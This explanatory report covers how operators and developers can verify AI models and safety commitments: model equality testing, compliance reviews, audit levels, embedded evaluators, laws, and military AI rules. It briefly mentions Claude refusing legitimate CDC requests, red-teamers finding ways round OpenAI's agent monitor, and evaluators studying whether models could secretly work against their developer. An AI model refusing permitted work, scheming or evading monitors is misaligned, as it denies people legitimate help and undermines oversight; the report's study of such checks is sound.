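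OpenAI also argues that cloud-only access rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model running on the weapon itself. A drone that has lost its radio link would need one. But a model in a data centre could in principle choose targets and send orders over a working link, so cloud-only access makes this use harder but doesn't rule it out.

A developer that can see how its model is used can usually also control that use. A company that runs and updates the classifiers can catch misuse, but it can also mistakenly block a legitimate request during an operation. The Pentagon's fear of outside interference therefore applies more to a hosted model than to the delivered model it was complaining about. An army that wants its supplier to have no power to interfere has to accept that the supplier cannot check how the model is used.

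### Changes the operator cannot see

The operator of a hosted model sees only the model's answers, so it may not notice if the provider replaces the model, compresses it to save money or adjusts its safeguards. A hospital that approved a model in March needs some way to tell whether it is still using the same model in June.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The user sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference copy of the model, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. Language models generate text partly at random, so two answers will often differ even if they come from the same model. The test therefore checks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source do.

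To measure similarity, Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt match. If *k* is this count, the distance between the service and the reference is

average *k* within the reference sample + average *k* within the service's sample − 2 × average *k* between the samples.

The distance should be close to zero if the same model wrote both samples. The user can check whether chance could explain a larger distance by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the samples and counting how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one.

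The test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, with about ten answers per prompt, in trials with known alterations such as compression (storing the model's numbers less precisely) and hidden watermarks. It also often detected small amounts of extra training. Training on computer code noticeably changed how a model continued Wikipedia articles, so a hospital can't assume that an update meant for programmers will leave the model's answers about medicines unchanged.

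Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. All claimed to offer one of four Llama models, and Meta had published the weights, so a reference copy was available. Eleven of the 31 gave answers that differed detectably from Meta's model, some by about as much as Llama differs from another company's model. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes of this kind. Each set of prompts cost less than a dollar to run.

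A detectable difference may not be harmful. On coding problems, the measured distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy differed. Percy Liang, a co-author of the paper, also co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider learned of the research before publication. Others can repeat the method using the published code and data, which reduces the concern about a possible conflict of interest.

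These results describe old models and services that may since have changed. More recently, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. It tested eight model configurations from three such services, and also used a separate fingerprinting method that tries to identify the model behind a service. One service's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from OpenAI's official versions on mathematics and science questions. A hospital that buys access through a reseller should therefore find out where the answers come from, though this result is no evidence against OpenAI's own service. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the questions the tester asked.

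A hospital using a closed model has no reference copy. It can save a set of answers when it approves the model and compare later answers with them, which would detect a change since approval but not a fault that was already there. It also has to choose a false alarm rate. A weekly test with a 5% rate would produce two or three false alarms a year, while a 1% rate would produce about one every two years but miss more real changes. The test prompts should include the rare requests that matter most, because a new safeguard that affects only questions about overdoses won't show up in answers about appointment letters.

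### What can partial remedies show?

A developer can let a customer choose a dated version of a model and promise not to alter it. The version label doesn't show whether the developer has kept the promise, but it makes the promise precise enough to test. The promise should also cover filters and hidden instructions, since the developer could keep the model fixed and change everything around it. The operator doesn't need this promise for a delivered model, because a deployed copy of Claude Gov cannot change by itself and Anthropic can only supply a replacement. However, a fixed model keeps its faults until someone replaces it.

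An operator who relies on notice of changes learns only what the developer decides to report. Developers' own accounts of changes to their safety frameworks have omitted many changes, so an operator should not treat silence about a model as proof that nothing has changed. The comparison test can support the developer's promise to give notice. If the test catches half of all unannounced changes, a breach is no longer profitable once *p* equals *g*, meaning that a developer caught changing a model secretly has to give up what it saved and pay the same amount again. The contract would have to state what counts as a change, or the parties will argue about statistics.

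Shared logs can show the developer how people use a model, or show the operator which version and safeguards handled each request. A party that keeps its own log can leave things out, so a log of misuse kept by the military is of little use to a developer unless someone else can check that it is complete. Secrecy is another obstacle, but the military could give Anthropic a monthly count of high risk scores without revealing any prompts. Anthropic could not tell from the count whether a particular use was forbidden, but a sudden rise would give it a reason to ask, and by Holmstrom's argument even an imperfect signal like this has some value.

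Cleared staff can see more than a count, but they may be unable to tell anyone. An engineer who learns of a forbidden use on a classified system can't simply describe it to managers who lack clearance, or to the public. The developer may hear only that its engineer has raised no objection, which could mean that nothing is wrong, that the engineer saw too little, or that the engineer was not free to speak. A contract can help by letting staff report a concern without giving details and by specifying what the developer may do in response. Detection also depends on how much use the staff see and how much misuse they recognise. If they see one use in ten and recognise half the misuse they see, a single misuse has a 5% chance of detection, and a penalty would have to be nineteen times the gain to deter it.

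Technical attestation could give either side evidence that does not depend on trusting the other. A chip can hold a secret key from its manufacturer and use it to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. A hospital could compare that fingerprint with the one for the version it approved. A developer could use the same method to confirm that its monitoring software was still running on an army's computers, without seeing any prompts. Both would have to trust the chip's maker, and the party that owns the computers would have to agree to the checks. The fingerprint only identifies the software that is running, so neither side could use it to confirm that the software is safe or that officers use its answers lawfully.

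Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer would remove the need to trust the chip, but they take a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues reported that a 2022 method took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model about a thousandth the size of the larger Llama models. They judged such methods too slow for large language models at the time.

A developer that won't be able to observe its model after delivery can also try to train restrictions into it beforehand. The operator can then test for refusals before accepting the model. But the model still can't verify who is asking or why, so it will refuse some legitimate requests and allow some forbidden ones. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and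 the agency to resolve it. Anthropic would have no similar way to learn of a forbidden request that Claude Gov had fulfilled, since only the people who made the request would see it.

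## Which outside checks can stand in for direct observation?

An outside reviewer can sometimes enter a developer's offices to see whether staff ran a promised test, which a hospital using the developer's model can't do. By reading the records of the decision to release a model, the reviewer can learn whether the developer followed its own rules, while trying to make the model write malware tests the model itself.

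### How would a compliance review work?

In a third-party compliance review, an independent body assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that could do this and found that none has all the necessary skills. The four largest accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and protect secrets, but know little about advanced AI. Evaluation firms such as METR understand the models but had never carried out a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that an accounting firm could lead the review and hire an evaluation firm to help.

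The reviewer's evidence falls into four tiers. Organisation charts and board minutes show how the company intends to govern itself. Process documents and approval emails show which procedures exist. Interviews and observation of staff at work show whether people follow those procedures. Logs, test results and access to the models let the reviewer compare what people say with what the systems did. A reviewer who reads only the documents can miss a breach completely.

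The reviewer also needs a way to decide whether the developer has kept a promise. Many promises in frameworks are too vague to mark as kept or broken, so grading the original wording relies heavily on interpretation. The developer can instead translate each promise into controls, which are specific, checkable steps. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The controls might include naming two employees to monitor the safety case and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls.

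Testing a random sample of controls can easily miss a single important failure. If five of a developer's 100 controls don't work, a reviewer who tests 20 at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one control has failed, the chance is 20%, even if that control is the one that should stop an unsafe release. A reviewer should therefore test all the critical controls and sample the rest.

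Reviewers also need to check whether the controls match the framework's rules. If OpenAI had written its disputed reading of the GPT-5.3-Codex rule into a control, a reviewer who tested only that control would have found nothing wrong.

After the review, the developer can keep the result secret, announce only that it took place, or publish a summary or a detailed report. Technology companies often advertise a security certificate and show the full report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues suggest that developers could share compliance findings with business customers in the same way, so a hospital can reasonably ask for them. The developer also has to decide whether a bad result will delay its releases, and committing to an answer before the review gives customers more assurance.

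Homewood and colleagues outline several versions of the review. In the minimal version, an accounting firm reads governance documents at a time that suits the developer, which then announces that a review took place. A hospital would learn almost nothing from that, because such a reviewer would catch few breaches. In a more ambitious version, an accounting firm and an evaluation firm would interview staff every year. The developer would publish the overall result and give important customers a summary. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either version in their first review.

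Reviews cost money and staff time, and they create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviewers who want a client's business next year may also pass it when it should fail.

Employees may hide problems from a reviewer because they fear for their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. An operator can't tell who is right, but employees who believe their former colleagues will probably tell reviewers less, even if OpenAI's account is correct.

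By 2025 Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission compliance reviews. An operator that counts on such a promise should ask when the last review took place, who carried it out and what the overall result was.

### How sure can an audit make an operator?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, so a high-level audit could find with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. The table shows what an operator could conclude from a favourable audit at each level.

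| Level | What the auditors do | What an operator could conclude | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test one system, usually for a few weeks, and take most of the company's statements on trust | Standard tests found no glaring problem in that system | Staff may not do what the documents describe | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Spend months repeating some internal tests, reading decision records and interviewing staff | The company followed its rules in the cases the auditors examined | Problems elsewhere, or deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
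| 3, high | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models and decisions | The company is very unlikely to have hidden a major training run or safety failure | Highly sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Add hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | The company complied, even if it was willing to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

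An operator that wants to know whether a developer complies with its framework needs at least a level 2 audit. In one of the paper's sample conclusions for this level, the auditors repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for one deployment. A level 1 audit can reveal that the paperwork contradicts the policy, but not that the paperwork is false.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all developers of advanced models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought the two higher levels were not yet feasible. Their cost estimates are rough, but even level 2 would be cheap if customers shared the bill. If 5,000 hospitals split a $1 million audit, each would pay $200. Getting the developer to open its records would probably be harder than raising the money.

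An audit can be accurate about everything it covered and still mislead an operator. Auditors might approve a developer's best-known product while a hospital uses a version adapted for medical records. The developer might relax a filter a week after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation gains tools that let it act over several days. A well-protected product may depend on training systems that a thief could break into. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to list its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. Until audits do that, the operator has to compare the audited version and settings with its own.

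The paper has many authors from organisations that carry out or promote outside assessment, including METR and Apollo Research, who have an interest in concluding that AI needs more of it. The paper nevertheless concedes that audits in other industries have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and says its own first two levels would probably miss it too.

### Which checks existed by late 2026?

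The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. They have had deeper access than most outside testers, who according to Brundage and colleagues usually see only what ordinary users see. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff and published more about its results than most government testers. Its tests can show a bank what a model can do, but not whether the developer followed its framework. The results also may not hold in the bank's own deployment. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much about other settings from such results.

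Besides testing models, METR (2025) has reviewed Anthropic's argument that two of its Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits at level 1. According to METR's *Updates*, METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that autumn. In these reviews, METR assesses whether the evidence supports Anthropic's claims about risk, so they are closer to a check of adequacy than of compliance.

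METR's reviews do not always cover Anthropic's decisions to withhold evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence.

Another kind of check tests whether a safeguard works. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A compliance review might have missed them, because OpenAI could keep a promise to monitor its agents even if the agents could evade the monitor.

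In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers work laptops, office space and tools similar to those of its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

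This is the strongest arrangement for an operator that cares about compliance, because METR can examine what Anthropic's staff do. METR could compare those practices with the framework, though the terms don't appear to require this. METR also refuses payment for risk assessments, as it explains in *Featured Research*, but it accepts access to models and free use of them.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Those in the lowest of its three tiers, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should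 have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may still do honest work, but an unfavorable report could cost Accenture its joint business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation fee.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out their terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether its models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
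- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and the terms support this. He also argues that the evaluators get far less than the employee-level access Altman promised, because the projects are short and the evaluators can talk only to certain people.

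The publication rules affect how an operator should read the eventual reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and an operator should take note of any such statement.

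The evaluators had to negotiate for terms like these, and nothing prevents Anthropic or OpenAI from offering less next time. On October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports.

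On September 29, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The auditor or evaluator is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). That standard measures a company against its own intentions, so one with modest intentions could pass easily. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore both report clean results without comparable checks.

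| Check | What it examines | Does it test compliance with the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| British and US government institutes | Models and their safeguards | No |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Whether the evidence supports Anthropic's claims about risk | Only incidentally |
| METR's researchers inside Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | It can, if METR chooses to |
| OpenAI's four embedded evaluators | Training, alignment tests, monitoring and the inside of models | No |
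| Outside auditors under the White House accord | Whether internal controls work as the company intends | Only where the framework requires the same controls |

### What do the laws add?

Under California's SB 53, the largest developers can be fined up to $1 million for not following their own frameworks, but only the Attorney General can seek the fines. The act doesn't require developers to hire outside assessors. It protects employees responsible for managing severe risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and they can sue an employer that retaliates. An operator, such as a hospital that relied on a test the developer skipped, can't sue under the act.

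New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the act gives customers no right to sue. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Those reports go to officials, so a bank that wants prompt warning of an incident still has to ask for it in its contract.

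Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, under SB 315. How much an operator learns from these audits will depend on whether the auditors test compliance, who chooses the auditors and how much of each report the public sees. A hospital will get no new evidence from the requirement for at least the next year.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models helps developers show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, implement it and report to the EU's AI Office. They must also bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Brundage and colleagues noted that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. Those companies must still obey the AI Act, but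 they can show compliance in other ways.

The European Commission enforces these duties, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that departs from its framework can be fined only if it also breaches a duty under the act. Companies that build a developer's model into their own AI systems can demand technical documentation and complain formally to the AI Office, but neither right brings compensation. A hospital that builds its own prescription checker on a model may qualify for these rights, but one that buys a finished product probably does not.

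The size of the fine matters when detection is unlikely. New York's $3 million fine would deter the developer in the earlier example little more than California's $1 million, because the developer gained $50 million by skipping a test. If that developer had $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, and a detection chance of about 8% would make skipping the test unprofitable. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and someone still has to find the breach.

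Brundage and colleagues judged that the California and New York acts only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, while the European code covers both fully. But like the frameworks, all three focus on large-scale harm, so none deals with a wrong dose given to one patient.

### How an outside check failed: the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration may let a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf. By the time it certified the 737 MAX, this practice had grown so much that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

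In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the aircraft's horizontal tail about four times as far. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

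In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the US Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived Federal Aviation Administration officials. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

Several official inquiries examined how the FAA had missed the danger. In 2019 a panel of aviation authorities from around the world found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA's test pilots knew MCAS had changed, but that key certification engineers, who needed this information, did not have it.

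In September 2020, a US House committee blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten and called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this, although some of the Boeing employees who represented the agency knew.

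In an internal survey cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39% of those employees reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

### Independence, access and payment

Boeing's representatives had expertise and access, but Boeing controlled their pay and promotion. METR's researchers at Anthropic are more independent because they work for someone else and may publish over Anthropic's objections. However, they still depend on Anthropic for access to its next model, whereas the FAA never depended on Boeing for access. The White House accord leaves this weakness in place, but a law guaranteeing auditors access would remove it.

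The FAA also had the legal right to ask about MCAS, but that right was of little use to officials who did not know the software had changed. A reviewer therefore needs notice of important changes and the freedom to look around without naming a document in advance. Employee-level access provides some of that freedom, much more than a six-week project on an agreed topic does.

Payment can compromise a reviewer who has full access. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A harsh audit would have put both sums at risk. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of payment, including regulators, insurers, business customers and an industry-wide levy, but say there is little evidence about which works best.

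Some see particular promise in insurers as an outside check, because insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. But a developer's insurer would worry mainly about losses the developer has to pay for. If a contract limits the developer's liability for a hospital's losses to a year's fees, the insurer has little reason to look for dosing errors. Auditors paid by hospitals would have more reason to look for them.

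Despite Boeing's failures, the case for delegation is strong. Roughly 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the FAA, supervised by an office of about 45 people. The FAA could not have done all that work itself, and it struggled to match the industry's salaries. Commercial aviation in rich countries also built an exceptional safety record while relying on delegation. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but limited the self-certification of safety-critical systems and gave whistleblowers more protection.

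The argument is at least as strong for AI. Developers have far more computing power and staff for testing than any outside evaluator, and they change their models within weeks. An operator that rejected every test a developer ran on its own model would have little evidence left. It makes more sense for the developer to run most tests and an outsider to repeat some, as in a level 2 audit, provided the outsider chooses which ones.

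The Boeing case also suggests that an outsider should always repeat tests of new features, late changes, and assumptions about how people will react. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. A developer makes the same kind of assumption when it relies on a tired pharmacist to catch the faults its model misses, and an auditor who never leaves the developer's offices cannot test that assumption.

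## How do militaries justify asking others to defer to them?

Armies rarely let auditors into their operations rooms, so a developer that supplies an army has to decide how far to accept its assurances. To support those assurances, armies usually point to their published rules, their lawyers, and the training and discipline of their personnel.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in national security, justifies deference mainly by appealing to military discipline. In it, President Trump attributes public trust in the US military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". He also tells agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that US forces depend on. A developer that agrees to this gives up its own means of stopping misuse. If it also accepts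 an "any lawful use" clause, the military's lawyers will normally be the first to judge what the clause permits.

In theory, these assurances let an army police itself without an outside observer. Personnel have rules to follow, lawyers object to plans that would break the law, and the threat of punishment deters anyone tempted to ignore the rules and the lawyers.

### What does the US directive on autonomous weapons require?

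The best-known published rule is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department replaced the text in January 2023. An unofficial copy is publicly available in AGORA as *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, like a missile that homes in on a ship an officer has chosen. Designers of both kinds must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

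That phrase allows weapons to fire without a person approving each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the words "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. A commander might exercise judgement beforehand, by setting a ship's gun to fire at any incoming missile for the next hour. Some flexibility makes sense, because a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. But Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgement is appropriate. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic made the same objection in nearly the same words, so the two count as one criticism. The criticism is fair because an outsider can't tell what would violate the phrase, which is also true of OpenAI's promise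 to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

The testing rules are more exact. According to the Department of War's summary of the 2023 text, a weapon must have proved reliable and effective under realistic conditions. It must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or request the operator's input. If its behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning, the department must test it again. A developer could ask to see the results on each point, although the army will often classify them.

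Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before troops receive the weapon, the same officials must agree again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. In 2023 the department set up a working group to help these officials, as DefenseScoop (2023) reported.

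### Which weapons avoid the senior review?

The senior review isn't required for semi-autonomous weapons or for certain autonomous weapons that an operator supervises, such as those defending a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or massive attack. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but not the legal review.

Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop that other policies covered them and that the department saw no need to add them. A developer whose model can find and exploit security flaws therefore gets no assurance from the directive about how the military will use that ability.

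A language model that suggests targets to an analyst probably isn't a weapon system at all, and a weapon that shows its operator possible targets is normally semi-autonomous. Neither would need the senior review, even if the person approving the targets hardly looked at them. The label therefore matters a great deal, and people disagree about it. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats this disagreement as a reason to update the definitions.

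It is unclear how often anyone has carried out the review. In 2019 a spokesperson said the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo it, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense (2023). Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, which would suggest restraint, or every one that did had received a waiver, which would suggest that the rule was worth little. The department could let outsiders tell which explanation is right by publishing the number of reviews, exemptions and waivers each year, without describing any weapon.

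An essay in War on the Rocks, written by someone who worked in the office that rewrote the directive, defends it as widely misunderstood. According to the essay, campaigners thought the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed the rules prohibited autonomous weapons. If so, staff may have been more cautious than the directive required, but that caution could disappear once someone corrected the misreading.

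### Has the United States changed its rules since 2023?

In June 2026 Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. Public reporting up to late November does not make clear whether the department met it, so a developer should ask which text is in force before relying on the 2023 version.

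The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and the guidance issued under it, which had included a public list of prohibited uses of AI. Trump ordered a classified annex to the new memorandum. Less of the policy will be public than before, so outsiders will have less to check conduct against.

The military had already changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes the new text, which is unclassified but unpublished. The latest public edition dates from 2018. The April text anticipates a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says US forces may need fully autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and keeps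 commanders responsible for obeying the law of war.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions. That may accurately describe present practice, but it is not a rule, and the doctrine evidently anticipates that the practice will change. A developer that wants a person to start every attack would need that promise in its contract.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's June draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the department's existing phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The department could then no longer drop the phrase on its own, but the phrase would remain just as vague.

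A treaty would bind the government more firmly. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the United States was expected to oppose talks on a binding treaty when countries met in Geneva in November. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and systems whose effects humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. The second prohibition would apply directly to a developer's main worry about its own models.

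### How do Britain's rules compare?

The British Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It is broader than the American directive because it covers AI throughout the ministry, including software that is not part of a weapon, such as a model that sorts intelligence reports. Each main branch of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life.

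The British wording on human control is hardly more precise. According to a comparison on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, JSP 936 requires "appropriate human oversight", related British policy speaks of meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Each version leaves the armed forces to decide what is appropriate. A developer choosing between American and British customers would get broader coverage from the British rules, but in both countries the officials who interpret the standard work for the organisation it is meant to restrain.

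### Do the armed forces follow their own AI rules?

In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published rare evidence on the Pentagon's progress with its plan for responsible AI. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with this plan. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks (45%) were unfinished in April. The responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts, and a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI, and later a reorganisation.

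The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a reliable rate, and some were at an early stage. But the officials were admitting shortcomings in their own projects, so their answers are more credible than a claim of full compliance would have been.

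Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. An official who ignored them may not have broken any rule. A developer reading American policy should therefore check whether a document is a directive, an instruction or a memo before deciding how much weight to give it.

### What does a legal review of a weapon cover?

Military lawyers assess whether forces could lawfully use a new weapon at all, and separately advise on whether a particular strike would be lawful. A soldier can still commit murder with a weapon that passes the first review, such as a rifle.

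Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the protocol, but it has required its own reviews since 1974. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They consider its expected use, not every possible misuse. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a "means or method of warfare" and needs a review.

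Neither the protocol nor US policy requires anyone to publish the result of a review, and the American and British governments normally keep their reviews confidential. The developer learns at most that a review took place and that the weapon passed. Within the US department, the general counsel, a civilian appointed by the president, can override the military lawyers.

The lawyers' conclusion also depends on technical evidence. To know how often a model mistakes a bus for an army truck, they need test results, which may come from the developer. The developer may then treat the legal review as independent confirmation that its model is safe enough, even though the lawyers took that point from the developer.

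A single review is much less useful when a weapon's software keeps changing. A bullet has the same effects ten years after its review, but a software update can change overnight what a weapon recognises as a target. The department wants more frequent updates. In September 2026 it issued an instruction requiring automated pipelines with built-in testing for continuous software delivery, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. Automated tests could measure a weapon's error rate after every update, but a lawyer would still have to decide whether the new rate was acceptable for use among civilians.

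Another memo from the same month shows how reviewers might cope. In it, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth says he wants lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. He also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use "unless a material change creates new risk" (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The department issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

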